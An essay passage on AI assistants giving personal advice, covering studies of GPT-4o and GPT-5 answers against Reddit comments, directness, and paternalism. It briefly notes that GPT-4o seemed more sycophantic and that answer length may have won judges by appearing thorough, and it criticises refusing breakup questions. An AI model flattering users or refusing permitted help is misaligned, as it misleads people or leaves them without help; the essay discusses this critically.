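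The judges ranked both models' answers above both human comments. The gap widened when they imagined the person following the advice for several months. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on most qualities, though GPT-5 seemed less sycophantic. The judges often recognised the models' answers as AI-written but still preferred them.

A second study suggests that length may have helped GPT-4o's answers in the first. The researchers had a language model improve the top Reddit comments, either by itself or guided by the first judges' suggestions. The unguided edits raised the average length from 113 words to 317, and 49 new judges ranked these versions best overall. The guided edits averaged only 120 words and ranked last. GPT-4o's original answers had averaged 191 words, so the first judges may also have been rewarding thoroughness or the appearance of it.

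People who post in a self-discipline forum usually know what they want to change and need help doing it, whereas the accountant doesn't know what she wants. Kumar and colleagues also measured how good the advice seemed, not whether anyone followed it or felt better. Their results support the claim that AI advice on an everyday problem can look better to experienced advisers than the best reply from a crowd of strangers, but not that the accountant should prefer it to advice from a friend who has known her for ten years.

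### When should an assistant be direct?

The argument against direct advice is that it may displace the user's judgement. The accountant knows things about her life that she would not think to type, and she will have to live with the result. She may also lose practice in weighing such choices herself. Cheng and colleagues fear this for people who use AI as an oracle. In the UK trial, most people said they had followed the chatbot's advice, which makes the worry harder to dismiss.

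Constant hedging also has drawbacks. Someone who has just arrived in a country, or whose partner has cut them off from their family, may have nobody else to ask. If the assistant tries to protect their independence by answering every question with more questions, it leaves them alone with the problem. They may also turn to a less careful adviser who will give them an answer.

A model that literally applied a rule against answering questions about breakups would do the most harm when someone is in danger. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that people bring ChatGPT deeply personal decisions and that some are in acute crisis. If a woman's partner hits her, the assistant should tell her plainly that she is in danger and help her contact people who can plan a safe way out.

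Much of the disagreement goes away if an assistant's directness depends on the evidence and not on the subject. An assistant can be direct about violence, an investment that is almost certainly a fraud, or a mistake in someone's reading of a contract. It can be just as direct in saying that a happiness forecast is too uncertain to justify choosing one city over another. It shouldn't give a confident verdict based on a weak forecast, or hide strong evidence in a balanced list of pros and cons.

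Some disagreement remains, because even a well-founded verdict could leave people less practised at deciding. One compromise is for the accountant to write down which way she leans, and why, before she reads the assistant's view. If she doesn't share her note until the assistant has answered, the assistant can't simply agree with her. This takes a few minutes, so it wouldn't suit an emergency, and no one has tested whether it protects people's judgement.

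Users may not want a frank adviser. In a survey of 148 students by Kumar and colleagues, only a minority preferred a coach-like chatbot for personal problems, and students who trusted AI more were more likely to want one that behaved like a friend. If that holds more widely, the people who trust an assistant most may choose the kind least likely to tell them their forecast is wrong.

### Is it paternalistic to correct a forecast?

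The accountant asked about a job, and the assistant told her that she is probably wrong about how she will feel. She might reasonably object that she didn't ask for that. Her hopes are part of her reason for going, and if an assistant talks people out of their hopes whenever those hopes conflict with survey averages, it is steering their lives even if it never tells them what to do.

The usual reply is that information leaves her free to choose. Telling her that people in surveys often get used to a raise doesn't stop her from taking the job, and it helps her if she wants the job because she thinks it will make her happier. Withholding the finding would also affect her decision, by leaving her with a doubtful belief.

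This reply works best when the belief concerns a means to something she wants, and less well when it has shaped what she wants. *Ecological Engineering*, a philosophical paper on helping people achieve their goals, notes that people reasonably disagree about whether respect for autonomy extends to goals that rest on false beliefs. The paper avoids the dispute by considering only measures that help people pursue the ends they already have. An assistant could do something similar by asking what she wants from the move. The research on adaptation is relevant if she wants to be happier, but mostly irrelevant if she wants to prove to herself that she can do the job. In that case, pressing it on her would replace her aim with the assistant's.

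Offering information can also influence a decision. In Walsh and Ayton's studies, a single sentence about other patients' happiness shifted people's predictions, even when the figure was made up. If someone is deciding whether to move away for a raise, an assistant that mentions how people adapt to a raise but not how they adapt to loneliness pushes them towards staying, even if it recommends nothing. The assistant can reduce this effect by covering both sides and saying where the figures come from, but it still has to decide what to mention.

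"Correcting" her forecast also assumes that the assistant has a better one, which nobody has shown for a move or a separation. A forecast can also help cause what it predicts. If the assistant tells her to expect months of loneliness, she may go home every weekend and never get to know anyone. The assistant would describe its forecast more accurately, and make it easier for her to reject, by presenting it as a second estimate, giving its reasons once, and dropping the matter if she still wanted to go.
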